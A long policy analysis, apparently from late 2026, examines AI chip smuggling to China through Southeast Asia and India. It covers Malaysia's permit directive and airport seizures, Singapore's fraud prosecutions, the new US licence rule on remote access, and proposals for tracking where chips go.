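Nvidia has narrowed its claim since 2025. In December 2026, Jensen Huang assured US lawmakers that Nvidia had not sold to customers it believed would divert chips. Unlike the 2025 statement, this could be true even if large numbers of Nvidia's chips reached China. Huang's assurance is close to the legal test of knowledge.

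### Do the controls still work?

Feith (2026) told the Senate banking committee in June that recent news suggested "vast quantities" of the most advanced US AI technology had reached China, potentially undermining years of policy. A year earlier, Grunewald and Fist had judged that smuggling was probably large enough to undermine the controls significantly. All three want stricter enforcement rather than an end to the controls.

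Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, accepts that smugglers have moved billions of dollars' worth of chips but says the controls have "already delivered meaningful results" in hampering China's access. It wrote this in a letter supporting a larger budget for BIS, so it had reason to argue both that the controls work and that they need more money. Other evidence also suggests that the controls have hampered China's access.

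Chinese buyers pay a premium of around 50 per cent for B200s on the black market, which suggests that the chips are still scarce or risky to supply. If smugglers could bring in as many as Chinese companies wanted, competition between dealers would push the premium down towards the cost of shipping. At the current premium, a buyer gets only about two-thirds as many B200s for the same money.

Chinese companies' legal purchases are stronger evidence that smuggled H100s were not easy to get. The companies imported almost US$18 billion worth of H20s before April 2025, although the H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's processing performance on the US government's measure. Companies with easy access to smuggled H100s would have had much less reason to spend so much on a weakened chip. Some would have chosen the H20 anyway, because its high memory bandwidth suits it to running trained models and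 it came with Nvidia's support, but it is hard to believe that these advantages explain the whole US$18 billion.

The quantities also suggest that the controls have partly worked. Epoch AI estimates that all the alleged diversions up to the end of 2025 amount to about a quarter of the computing power that China had legally imported or made itself. Its central estimate of smuggling, which allows for undetected cases, is a little over half of that computing power. Smuggling on that scale is serious, but even with the smuggled chips, China had only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power. Nobody can observe how much it would have had without controls, and other factors might have limited its share.

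The controls also hinder large buyers more than small ones. An AI developer that needs 100,000 of the newest chips in one place cannot easily collect them from dealers who sell a few hundred at a time, and a large secret order carries a high risk of discovery. But enough chips already get through to supply a military laboratory that needs eight.

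## What have the transit countries done?

Malaysia and Singapore have both used their own laws against suspected chip smuggling. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required permits for advanced AI chips that leave the country or pass through it, and its customs officers have seized two large cargoes of servers. Singapore has charged five people and six companies over server purchases, mainly with fraud and money laundering.

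### Malaysia's permit rule

In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken Malaysian law. According to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used* (2025), the ministry added that AI servers were not controlled goods in Malaysia and that data centres were "free to make their own commercial decisions". It also offered to help other governments monitor trade in goods subject to their export controls.

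Malaysia found no evidence of illicit trade in advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). The newspaper's story about the engineers could still be true, because they had brought their data to the chips and no chip had to leave the country.

On 14 July 2025, less than a month after its statement, the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) began controlling the export, transit and transshipment of the chips through its *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025). The directive covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, the same threshold as in the US rules. It also covers some weaker chips, and computers that contain any of these chips. MITI announced it as a rule on US-origin chips, but Baker McKenzie's briefing *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI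 chips* points out that the directive itself has no such limit.

An exporter goes through up to four steps:

1. It compares the product with the thresholds. If the product meets them, or the exporter can't tell, it fills in a form giving the chip model, the end user, the intended use and the final destination.
2. It sends the form to the ministry's Strategic Trade Secretariat at least 30 days before the goods move.
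3. The secretariat decides whether the shipment needs a permit.
4. If so, the exporter applies for one, attaching a re-export licence from the country the goods originate in and the manufacturer's export classification.

The fourth step gives US law some force inside Malaysia. A reseller that wants to send H100s from Penang to Hong Kong is very unlikely to get a US licence, and without one it can't complete the Malaysian application. Malaysian officials can then open the warehouse and stop the shipment for lack of a Malaysian permit, without help from US officers.

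MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* confirms that the rule applies in free trade zones, where goods often stop on their way between two other countries. It also tells exporters to watch for shell companies, large orders from unknown buyers and goods sent to a free trade zone with no clear onward destination.

Someone who knowingly breaks the rule faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million ringgit (about US$2.4 million), or both. A company can be fined up to 20 million ringgit (about US$4.9 million). All these limits are halved for unintentional violations. The maximum company fine is about two-fifths of the value of the cargo seized in October 2026, so losing that cargo would cost a smuggler more than the fine.

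### The weapons test

MITI's procedure is broader than the law it rests on. The directive relies on a "catch-all" clause in the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which lets officials control goods that are not on Malaysia's list of strategic items. It requires exporters to notify the ministry only if they know or have reasonable grounds to suspect that the chips are for a "restricted activity". The Act defines this as activity that supports weapons of mass destruction, or dealings with people engaged in such activity.

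A Chinese company that wants H100s to train a chatbot would not obviously meet that definition. The guideline still tells exporters to submit the form for any chip above the thresholds, whatever its use. Baker McKenzie concluded that it was unclear how closely MITI would scrutinise ordinary commercial exports, including those to Chinese technology companies.

A smuggler could therefore admit having no permit and argue that the law did not require one. Prosecutors would have an easier case if the smuggler had also lied on a customs form, because they could charge the lie separately.

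Malaysia could remove the problem by putting the chips on its strategic items list, because listed goods need a permit regardless of what the exporter suspects. MITI's *Malaysia Regulates Trade of US AI Chips* (2025) described the directive as a way to close gaps while the ministry reviewed that option. The chips were apparently still off the list in July 2026, when Malaysia filed a notice with the World Trade Organization, *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026), that classes them as "unlisted strategic goods".

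The directive took effect two and a half years into the three-year period that C4ADS studied, too late to cover United Despatch Agent's two consignments to Chengdu.

### The seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport

On 15 October 2026, customs officers found 30 servers with advanced AI chips in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's main airport. They announced the seizure on 28 October. The servers were being shipped from one Asian country to another, and the paperwork described them as electronic components. Customs said the re-export needed a permit, which the shipper did not have.

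Fortune valued the cargo at about US$12.2 million, nearly as much as C4ADS's 50 shipments combined. All 30 servers had arrived under a single air waybill, the document an airline issues for a cargo, according to the newsletter *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (Popular AI, 2026), which cites the Malaysian news agency Bernama.

Officials did not name the country of origin, the destination or the chips. The October servers were worth about US$407,000 each, compared with US$180,000 each for the 72 that customs had seized at the airport in June. The October value is closer to the US$489,000 that a rack with eight B200s could fetch in China in 2025. The later cargo may have held newer chips, or more of them per server, unless customs valued the two shipments differently.

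Customs suspects that one syndicate was behind both cargoes. AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026) reports that officials linked the group to at least five cases, with seizures together worth more than 100 million ringgit (about US$24 million). The June and October cargoes alone were worth 102.4 million ringgit, so the other cases were small if the total is not much more than 100 million.

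In both June and October, customs called in a Malaysian company that had facilitated the shipment, but did not name it. Police had made no arrests by the October briefing, according to Popular AI. The investigators' harder task is to find out who owned the servers and who was meant to receive them.

### Why Singapore charges fraud

Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said in November 2026 that the country "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries". The ministry still expects companies to take those controls into account, and does not condone using Singapore connections to evade them through fraud or other dishonesty.

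Singapore's prosecutors can't charge someone merely for exporting an H100 without a US licence. But a company that lies to a supplier to get one may have committed fraud under Singapore's Penal Code, wherever the chip ends up.

Singapore's case against the Aperia Group, three Singapore companies that bought servers from Dell, Super Micro and Asus, rests on alleged false statements to those suppliers. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), three Aperia executives allegedly told the suppliers between November 2023 and February 2025 that an Aperia company would be the end user, knowing that this was false. The police statement does not mention China or export controls.

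| Accused | Position | Main accusation | First charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei Zhaolun | Chief executive, Aperia | Conspiring to deceive suppliers about the end user; money laundering | February 2025 |
| Aaron Woon Guo Jie | Head of sales, Aperia | As for Wei | February 2025 |
| Jenny Lim | Chief financial officer, Aperia | As for Wei | April 2026 |
| Li Ming | Controller of another company, Luxuriate Your Life | Telling Super Micro that the company would keep its servers and lease them out | February 2025 |
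| Shi Bingzhe | Director of Superphi; chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial | Acquiring 917 servers while having reason to believe they came from Aperia's fraud | November 2026 |

Hess (2026) reports in *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips* that Wei has pleaded not guilty. Hess describes the case as involving servers rerouted to China, which goes further than the charges. Chua (2026) reports in *Nvidia chips case* that preliminary investigations traced servers from Dell and Super Micro to companies in Singapore and then to Malaysia. The authorities said the servers most likely contained items under US export controls, but in 2025 they did not know the servers' final destination.

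That gap is less important in a fraud case, where prosecutors have to show that the executives lied about who would use the servers. They can do this with evidence that the servers went to another company, even one in Singapore. The suppliers' emails and order forms are likely to matter more than customs records from Malaysia or Hong Kong. Prosecutors have not accused the suppliers or Nvidia of wrongdoing, according to The Edge Singapore.

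Fraud carries up to 20 years in prison for each charge, the same maximum as a criminal violation of the US export rules.

### The money and the 917 servers

The laundering charges suggest how profitable the business may have been. Wei is accused of putting S$38 million (about US$30 million) of criminal proceeds towards a S$55 million house, according to CNA's *Tech firm CEO charged with laundering S$38 million in bungalow purchase* (2026). The alleged proceeds are more than twice the value of the 50 shipments in C4ADS's study. The police have barred the sale of the house, and the court raised Wei's bail to S$1.25 million.

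By charging Shi, the police moved one step further down the supply chain. Superphi and NJ Global Financial bought the 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions, and Shi faces one charge per transaction, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). Both companies are also before the courts. At the price EarthMade Computer paid in California, 917 servers would cost about US$258 million, about 19 times the value of C4ADS's 50 shipments. This comparison is only rough, because the police have not said which chips the servers held.

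Prosecutors allege that Shi had reason to believe the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud. If a court accepts this, resellers in Singapore could be liable for handling servers that someone else obtained by lying, even if they broke no export rule themselves. But the case against Shi depends on the one against Aperia, because the servers were not proceeds of fraud if Aperia told its suppliers the truth.

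### Where the fraud approach falls short

Fraud requires deception, so a company that planned to run its own servers when it ordered them, but later sold them to a dealer in Hong Kong, would not have defrauded its supplier by placing the order. It would still have broken US law by sending them there without a licence.

Prosecutors also need evidence of the lie. In the Megaspeed case, much of it may be abroad, in records that Singapore's police have struggled to obtain. None of the six people still under investigation has been in Singapore since the inquiry began. In the Aperia case, by contrast, the police could arrest suspects and freeze a house.

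The US and Singapore were slow to share information about Megaspeed. US authorities had been investigating the company since 2024, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). But Singapore's government says it first learned of their interest in June 2025, when BIS inspected the company.

Singapore did not change its approach after the US blacklisted Megaspeed in November 2026. The next day, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore was looking at whether the company had broken local laws, and that discussions with US authorities were continuing.

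### Vietnam, India, Thailand and Hong Kong

India controls exports of dual-use goods through a list called SCOMET. It also belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that agree on which dual-use goods to control. The United States set its performance thresholds for AI chips outside that group, so India's membership does not oblige it to adopt them.

Thailand passed a law in 2019 on trade in items related to weapons of mass destruction. Like Malaysia's directive, it is hard to apply to AI chip sales because most buyers have no evident connection with such weapons. Vietnam issued a decree on strategic trade control in October 2025, a year after Etron Vietnam sent its second batch of A100s to Hong Kong.

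The evidence about companies in these three countries came from researchers, journalists and US prosecutors, not from local prosecutions.

Hong Kong's position is closer to a refusal. In October 2022 its chief executive, John Lee, said that the city would carry out United Nations sanctions but had no legal basis for acting on those imposed by individual countries. He was talking about a yacht linked to a Russian businessman under Western sanctions, but the same reasoning would apply to a US licence requirement for GPUs.

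### What the governments stand to gain or lose

Malaysia's data centres need American chips, and their customers include Chinese companies. The permit rule is well suited to protecting this business because it restricts chips leaving Malaysia but lets the data centres keep importing chips and renting out computing power. Dealers who fly servers through the airport to other countries do face the restriction, but they bring Malaysia far less investment than data centres do.

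US pressure probably influenced the timing. MITI announced the rule about a week after reports that Washington was considering limits on AI chip exports to Malaysia and Thailand (Chee 2025, *Malaysia Puts US AI Chips On Tighter Export Control*). Such limits could have delayed every new data centre in Malaysia, and controlling outgoing chips was an easy way to try to avoid them.

Singapore faced a similar threat in January 2025, when US lawmakers singled it out in a letter calling for strict licensing for countries that would not crack down on shipments to China. Singapore charged Wei, Woon and Li the following month. The government says it acted on an anonymous tip, not at another country's request. The tip and the US threat could both explain the charges, since a government worried about losing access to chips has good reason to take such a tip seriously.

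Tan See Leng, then a trade minister, told parliament in February 2025 that Singapore had a national interest in securing "leading-edge technology" and in protecting the integrity of its business environment. Prosecuting buyers who lie to their suppliers serves both aims, because server makers that can't trust Singaporean customers may stop selling to them.

Openly enforcing American controls could also harm relations with China, a major trading partner for the whole region. When the reports about Malaysia appeared in June 2025, China's foreign ministry said it opposed coercing other countries to restrict cooperation with China. Malaysia's directive does not name China, and Singapore's fraud law applies whoever the final buyer is, so both governments can tell Beijing that they are enforcing their own laws. If Singapore enforced US export controls as such, it would also find it harder to refuse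 a Chinese request to enforce China's export controls.

These interests give governments much less reason to act against remote access. A Malaysian data centre that rents GPUs to a Chinese company, and tells its supplier so, does not need a Malaysian export permit and has not deceived anyone.

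## Can new licence rules and chip tracking close the routes?

Since 19 November 2026, a new rule has generally required a US licence to send a restricted chip to Malaysia. Of the three countries on C4ADS's routes, only India can still import an H100 for an ordinary local buyer without one. The rule also restricts renting chips to Chinese companies. Congress is considering a bill that would require a way to check where exported chips have gone.

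Anyone who shipped A100s from Malaysia, India or Vietnam to Hong Kong, the last leg of the route, already needed a licence, and that law has not changed. The new measures are meant to keep chips away from people who would make that shipment, or to detect diversions afterwards.

### The May 2026 guidance on Chinese companies abroad

On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that exporters need a licence to send restricted chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary, wherever the subsidiary is. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) covers any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

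The requirement dates from November 2023. The AI Diffusion Rule made it part of a worldwide licensing system that BIS then declined to enforce, so some exporters asked whether the older requirement had lapsed too. BIS said it had not. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026), a legal briefing, advises exporters to keep applying for licences for such sales unless an exception is available.

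A supplier that sold servers to a Chinese-owned company in Malaysia in late 2025 might have believed, or found it convenient to believe, that it needed no licence, but that excuse is now much weaker. The guidance let genuine data centre operators keep using, storing and servicing the chips they already had until BIS told them otherwise.

Etron Vietnam, whose parent is in Suzhou, is the kind of buyer the guidance covers, but it sent its A100s to Hong Kong in 2024, before the confusion arose. The guidance does not affect sales to locally owned resellers, which can pass chips on to China just as easily.

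### Licences for five more countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security went much further with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which it issued on 16 November. As an interim final rule, it took effect on publication three days later, but it remains open to public comment until 19 January 2027.

The rule requires a licence to send restricted chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, because BIS sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The rule covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a country, so a distributor in Kuala Lumpur now needs US permission to sell an H100 server to a reseller in Penang.

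| Movement of an A100 or H100 | Licence needed in 2024? | Licence needed since 19 November 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan to a Malaysian-owned company | No | Yes |
| One Malaysian-owned company to another | No | Yes |
| India to a Malaysian-owned company | No | Yes |
| Taiwan to an Indian-owned company | No | No, unless the chips are for a data centre that rents heavily to Chinese companies |
| Taiwan to a Vietnamese-owned company | Yes | Yes |
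| Malaysia, India or Vietnam to Hong Kong | Yes | Yes |

The third row covers the trade All Eyes on Wagner found between Beehive Tech Solutions in Mumbai and two Malaysian buyers.

According to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the exporter reports the shipments monthly. Microsoft can therefore keep equipping its Malaysian data centres without a licence for each delivery.

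The exemption could also appeal to smugglers, who often buy through American companies already. Eligibility depends on who receives the chips, so an American reseller could not use the exemption to supply an independent Malaysian buyer, but a front company in Texas with its own Malaysian subsidiary might qualify on paper. BIS could at least check the addresses listed in the monthly reports. But the rule would not stop a smuggler from buying chips inside the United States and shipping them under a false description.

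### What changes for Vietnam and India

The rule changes very little for Vietnam. It restores the licence requirements that applied to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 before the AI Diffusion Rule, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. If Vietnam is still in D:1, as it was in 2024, its buyers need a licence, as they did then.

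Vietnam's record suggests that the same licence requirement may have limited effect in Malaysia. Etron Vietnam sent 24 A100s to Hong Kong in July and October 2024, eight months or more after the requirement for Vietnam took effect. The chips may have entered the country before then, but this would point to another limit of licensing, since it cannot keep out chips that have already arrived.

Malaysia has far more of these chips than Vietnam ever had. It imported about US$11.3 billion of GPUs in the sixteen months to April 2025, most of which needed no licence. Owners now need permission to sell them within Malaysia, but that rule is unlikely to deter an owner who is already willing to ship an H100 to Hong Kong illegally.

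The obvious gap is India, where a reseller with no Chinese parent can still buy H100s without a licence. The only US requirement applies when the reseller sends them on to a restricted destination. BIS could close the gap by naming India as a sixth country, but this would strain relations with India somewhat, because it belongs to a group that gets favourable treatment under US export rules.

The rule indirectly affects part of the Indian trade. Shreya Life Sciences, the Mumbai company that reportedly supplied Russia, got most of its H100 servers from Malaysia. Suppliers would now need a licence to bring such servers into Malaysia.

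### The limits on renting

Before November, BIS did not regard renting out computing power as an export. It took that view in a 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley.

The new rule mostly leaves that interpretation in place and controls the supply of hardware instead. A company needs a licence to send restricted chips to a data centre in any country if it knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS reviews these applications case by case.

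"Significant" means a total processing performance of more than 12 million, the equivalent of roughly 760 H100s (95 servers with eight each) or 330 B200s. A data centre could probably have rented a Chinese company all the chips in C4ADS's 50 shipments without reaching that limit.

Morrison Foerster explains that the limit also applies across "linked data centres", which share work over a network as if they were one site. Otherwise an operator could avoid it by dividing a large cluster between several buildings. A Chinese developer might still rent from several unrelated companies, each below the limit, but training one large model across their machines would be much harder.

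The rule also covers changes after the sale. If a data centre in Johor buys GPUs for local customers and later rents a large share of them to a Chinese company, its owner or operator must apply for a licence. Operators that already had such customers must get one by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, or "face future export restrictions".

Commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show, are exempt because BIS does not consider them the same security threat. The exemption is hard to police because ByteDance and Alibaba both run very large recommender systems and also develop AI models, and the same GPUs can do either job. An operator would have to know both who its customer was and what the customer was running.

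This part of the rule is relevant to Megaspeed, the third subject of C4ADS's study, rather than to the 50 shipments. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor owned by the Malaysian group YTL. A similar arrangement above the limit would now need a licence. In the rule, BIS also makes claims about the legal status of older arrangements of this kind. Morrison Foerster calls those claims "significant but contestable", so some operators may face arguments about rentals they thought were lawful.

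### The first weeks

The most drastic effect so far is Nvidia's reported instruction to its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The Financial Times published the report on 26 November, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). Dell and Super Micro told buyers about the halt, but it was unclear whether it was temporary.

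A complete halt goes further than the rule, which allows shipments with a licence. Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026). The length of the halt depends on that. During the halt, intermediaries in these countries cannot get new servers through Nvidia's normal sales chain, but they can still buy from existing owners or from suppliers elsewhere.

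Much of the burden falls on companies that nobody has accused of smuggling. An executive at a cloud provider told the Financial Times that the rule came with "no guidance on execution" and that nobody knew how to apply for the new licence while the 90 days were running out. According to TechSpot, some bankers have stopped issuing about US$500 million in credit to Aolani, a Singapore cloud company that planned to lease computing power to ByteDance.

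The rule's unusual origin may have added to the confusion. BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Stan, had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

Malaysia has a lot of investment at stake. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing made up 35 per cent of the investment the country approved in the first nine months of 2026, or 123.5 billion ringgit (about US$30 billion). A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not left the market. A former manager of a Malaysian data centre project thought that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". This is one anonymous person's guess, but a large drop is plausible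 if operators reserved electricity for Chinese customers they can no longer serve.

The Malaysian government has complained less than might be expected. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that data centre operators should comply with the US chip rules (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). He also asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and how they apply to data centres that serve third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). Companies in Malaysia need clearer guidance and support, according to The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026).

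The rule seems to have worried at least one dealer, Runli Tech, which warned customers about GPUs held in Malaysia. The warning may also have been meant to prepare them for higher prices.

### Checking where a chip is

Licence rules determine who may receive a chip, but someone still has to check whether it stays with that recipient. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divides this checking into three questions: where the chips are, who has acquired or is accessing them, and what they are used for. Technical tracking mainly helps with location.

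Nvidia announced optional monitoring software in December 2025. An operator, such as one of Nvidia's cloud partners, installs a small program that sends readings from its GPUs, including power use, errors and how busy the chips are, to a portal run by Nvidia. Reuters reported at the time that the software could also indicate which country a chip was in, and that Nvidia would offer this first for its Blackwell chips.

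For an honest operator, the software is mainly a maintenance tool. It could also have made the dispute over Megaspeed's 136,000 GPUs easier to resolve, because a chip that reports regularly from a known site is better evidence than one boxed in a warehouse. But operators choose whether to install it, and a company that plans to divert its servers has no reason to. Nvidia could require the software as a condition of supply or partner status, so that a refusal would at least be a warning sign.

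Software can estimate location from network delay. A trusted server sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer correctly, using a secret key stored in its hardware, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds cannot have come from more than 1,000 kilometres away:

distance ≤ (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond

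If the trusted server is in Singapore, a reply from Kuala Lumpur, about 310 kilometres away, takes at least 3 milliseconds. It usually takes somewhat longer, because cables do not run straight and network equipment adds delay. A reply from Hong Kong, nearly 2,600 kilometres away, takes at least 26 milliseconds. A chip that responds in under 10 milliseconds is therefore not in Hong Kong or mainland China.

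Someone can make a chip seem farther from the server than it is by delaying its reply, but they can't make it seem closer while its key is secure, because no signal travels faster than light. If somebody extracts the key, another machine could answer in the chip's place.

A slow reply is harder to interpret, since the chip may have moved or the network may be congested. The method also works less well near a border. Hanoi is only about 150 kilometres from China, so a chip shown to be within 300 kilometres of Hanoi could still be in China. Servers in several places would narrow down the chip's location, if the network was good enough.

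The greatest weakness of chip tracking is that a chip cannot respond while it is in a crate or warehouse, or on a network with no outside connection, which a military laboratory might prefer anyway. Inspectors would know that the chip was missing, and perhaps when it last reported, but would still have to find it. Older chips are another problem. The shipments All Eyes on Wagner identified on C4ADS's routes were mostly A100s, many of which will stay in use without tracking.

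Even a perfect location check would not have detected rentals, because a company in Shenzhen can train a model on a GPU that stays in Johor.

### Chip bills in Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The bill would give the Commerce Secretary a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer abroad. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether someone has diverted the chip, as far as available techniques make this practicable.

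The Commerce Department could choose location signals, company attestations or inspections for this, and one method would be enough, so software tracking may not be required. Rehman, a blogger who admits having no legal experience, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits rather than surprise ones, so a dishonest company could prepare for them. The replica servers alleged in the Super Micro case support this objection.

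The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and has not confirmed his account. Its work on location software makes the account believable, at least for newer chips.

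Supporters want to pass the bill and two others as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. One is the AI Overwatch Act, which Senator Jim Banks got into the Senate's version in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The other, the MATCH Act, concerns chipmaking equipment. By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026).

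On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate banking committee, signalled support for the chip measures. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes his approval as the last one needed. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes Politico's more cautious description of it as a significant endorsement of measures that committee lawmakers want included in the defence bill. Congress had not passed the package by early December, so none of the three bills was law.

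The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It would have little direct effect on smuggling, because those sales are effectively barred already. It would mainly stop the president from relaxing the policy for Blackwell as he did for the H200. The Chip Security Act's tracking requirement addresses the routes more directly, but someone who ships A100s to Hong Kong without a licence will not comply with it.

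### C4ADS's recommendations

C4ADS calls for "sustained coordination" between BIS and regional partners, meaningful checks on end users after a sale, and a continuing obligation on companies to comply. The November rule helps most with company compliance.

The new licence rule requires data centres and exporters to investigate their customers, including indirect Chinese ownership. Because transfers within Malaysia and changes of use now need licences, the obligation continues when a server changes hands. In May 2025 BIS had only recommended that suppliers visit data centres and obtain written statements about what the sites could support, according to WorldECR (2025), a trade-controls publication. BIS also suggested that cloud companies confirm they had no customers with headquarters in China. Those recommendations could help companies that wanted to comply, but BIS can enforce a licence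 requirement.

The rule does less to strengthen checks after a sale. BIS can identify the buyer before the chips leave and attach conditions to the licence, but someone still has to visit the site. One BIS officer in Singapore may cover most of Southeast Asia, and the agency now has to review licence applications from five more countries. If Congress passes the Chip Security Act, BIS could use automated location checks and reserve visits for chips that stop responding or seem to have moved.

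Coordination has improved, mostly under pressure. BIS has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tougher licence rules. After BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, Malaysia said it would advise every data centre operator in the country not to host or provide services to them. Malaysia was already considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of high-performance chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

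The blacklisting also showed that US coordination with Malaysia needs to improve. BIS listed PT Megaspeed International, Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary, under Malaysia, and Tan reports that Malaysian officials found no such company operating there. Checking with Malaysia before publication would probably have caught the error.

### Will the trade move?

Smugglers have moved before, or at least settled where the rules were looser. The 2023 rule covered Vietnam but not Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, and most of the large schemes that US prosecutors later described went through those three. This is consistent with smugglers moving to avoid the rule, but those countries also had ports, server factories and a data centre boom that would have attracted smugglers anyway.

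India is a likely next route because its large technology industry would provide cover and ordinary buyers there don't need a licence. But smugglers would need new forwarders, new ways to pay and new buyers whose orders looked plausible. Sellers will also be more suspicious of a sudden rise in orders from a country just outside the rule. Licensing can reduce the trade without ending it if each move makes the chips more expensive or slower to arrive.

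The limit on rentals could increase smuggling. If many of the Chinese companies that rent GPUs abroad lose that access in February, some will look for smuggled chips instead. Data centres that lose Chinese customers may also have servers to sell quickly, and a few of their buyers could be dealers. BIS can reduce this risk by licensing rentals it considers safe, but it has not shown how readily it will.

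Jensen Huang argues that tighter rules will push China towards its own chips, and that the United States should keep selling to Chinese companies so that they stay dependent on American technology. Beijing has promoted domestic alternatives for years. When the three chip bills entered the defence package in July, it called such curbs a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

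Chinese buyers still behave as though they lack a good substitute for Nvidia's chips. TechSpot reports that the country's leading AI developers rely heavily on Nvidia, above all for the early stages of training, which need the most computing power, and dealers in China could charge a premium for B200 racks in 2025. Huang's argument is stronger in the long run, because every Chinese company that gives up on Nvidia becomes a customer for Huawei and helps to pay for its next chip. But Beijing restricted imports of the H20 even when Washington allowed them, so looser US rules would not necessarily keep those customers with Nvidia.
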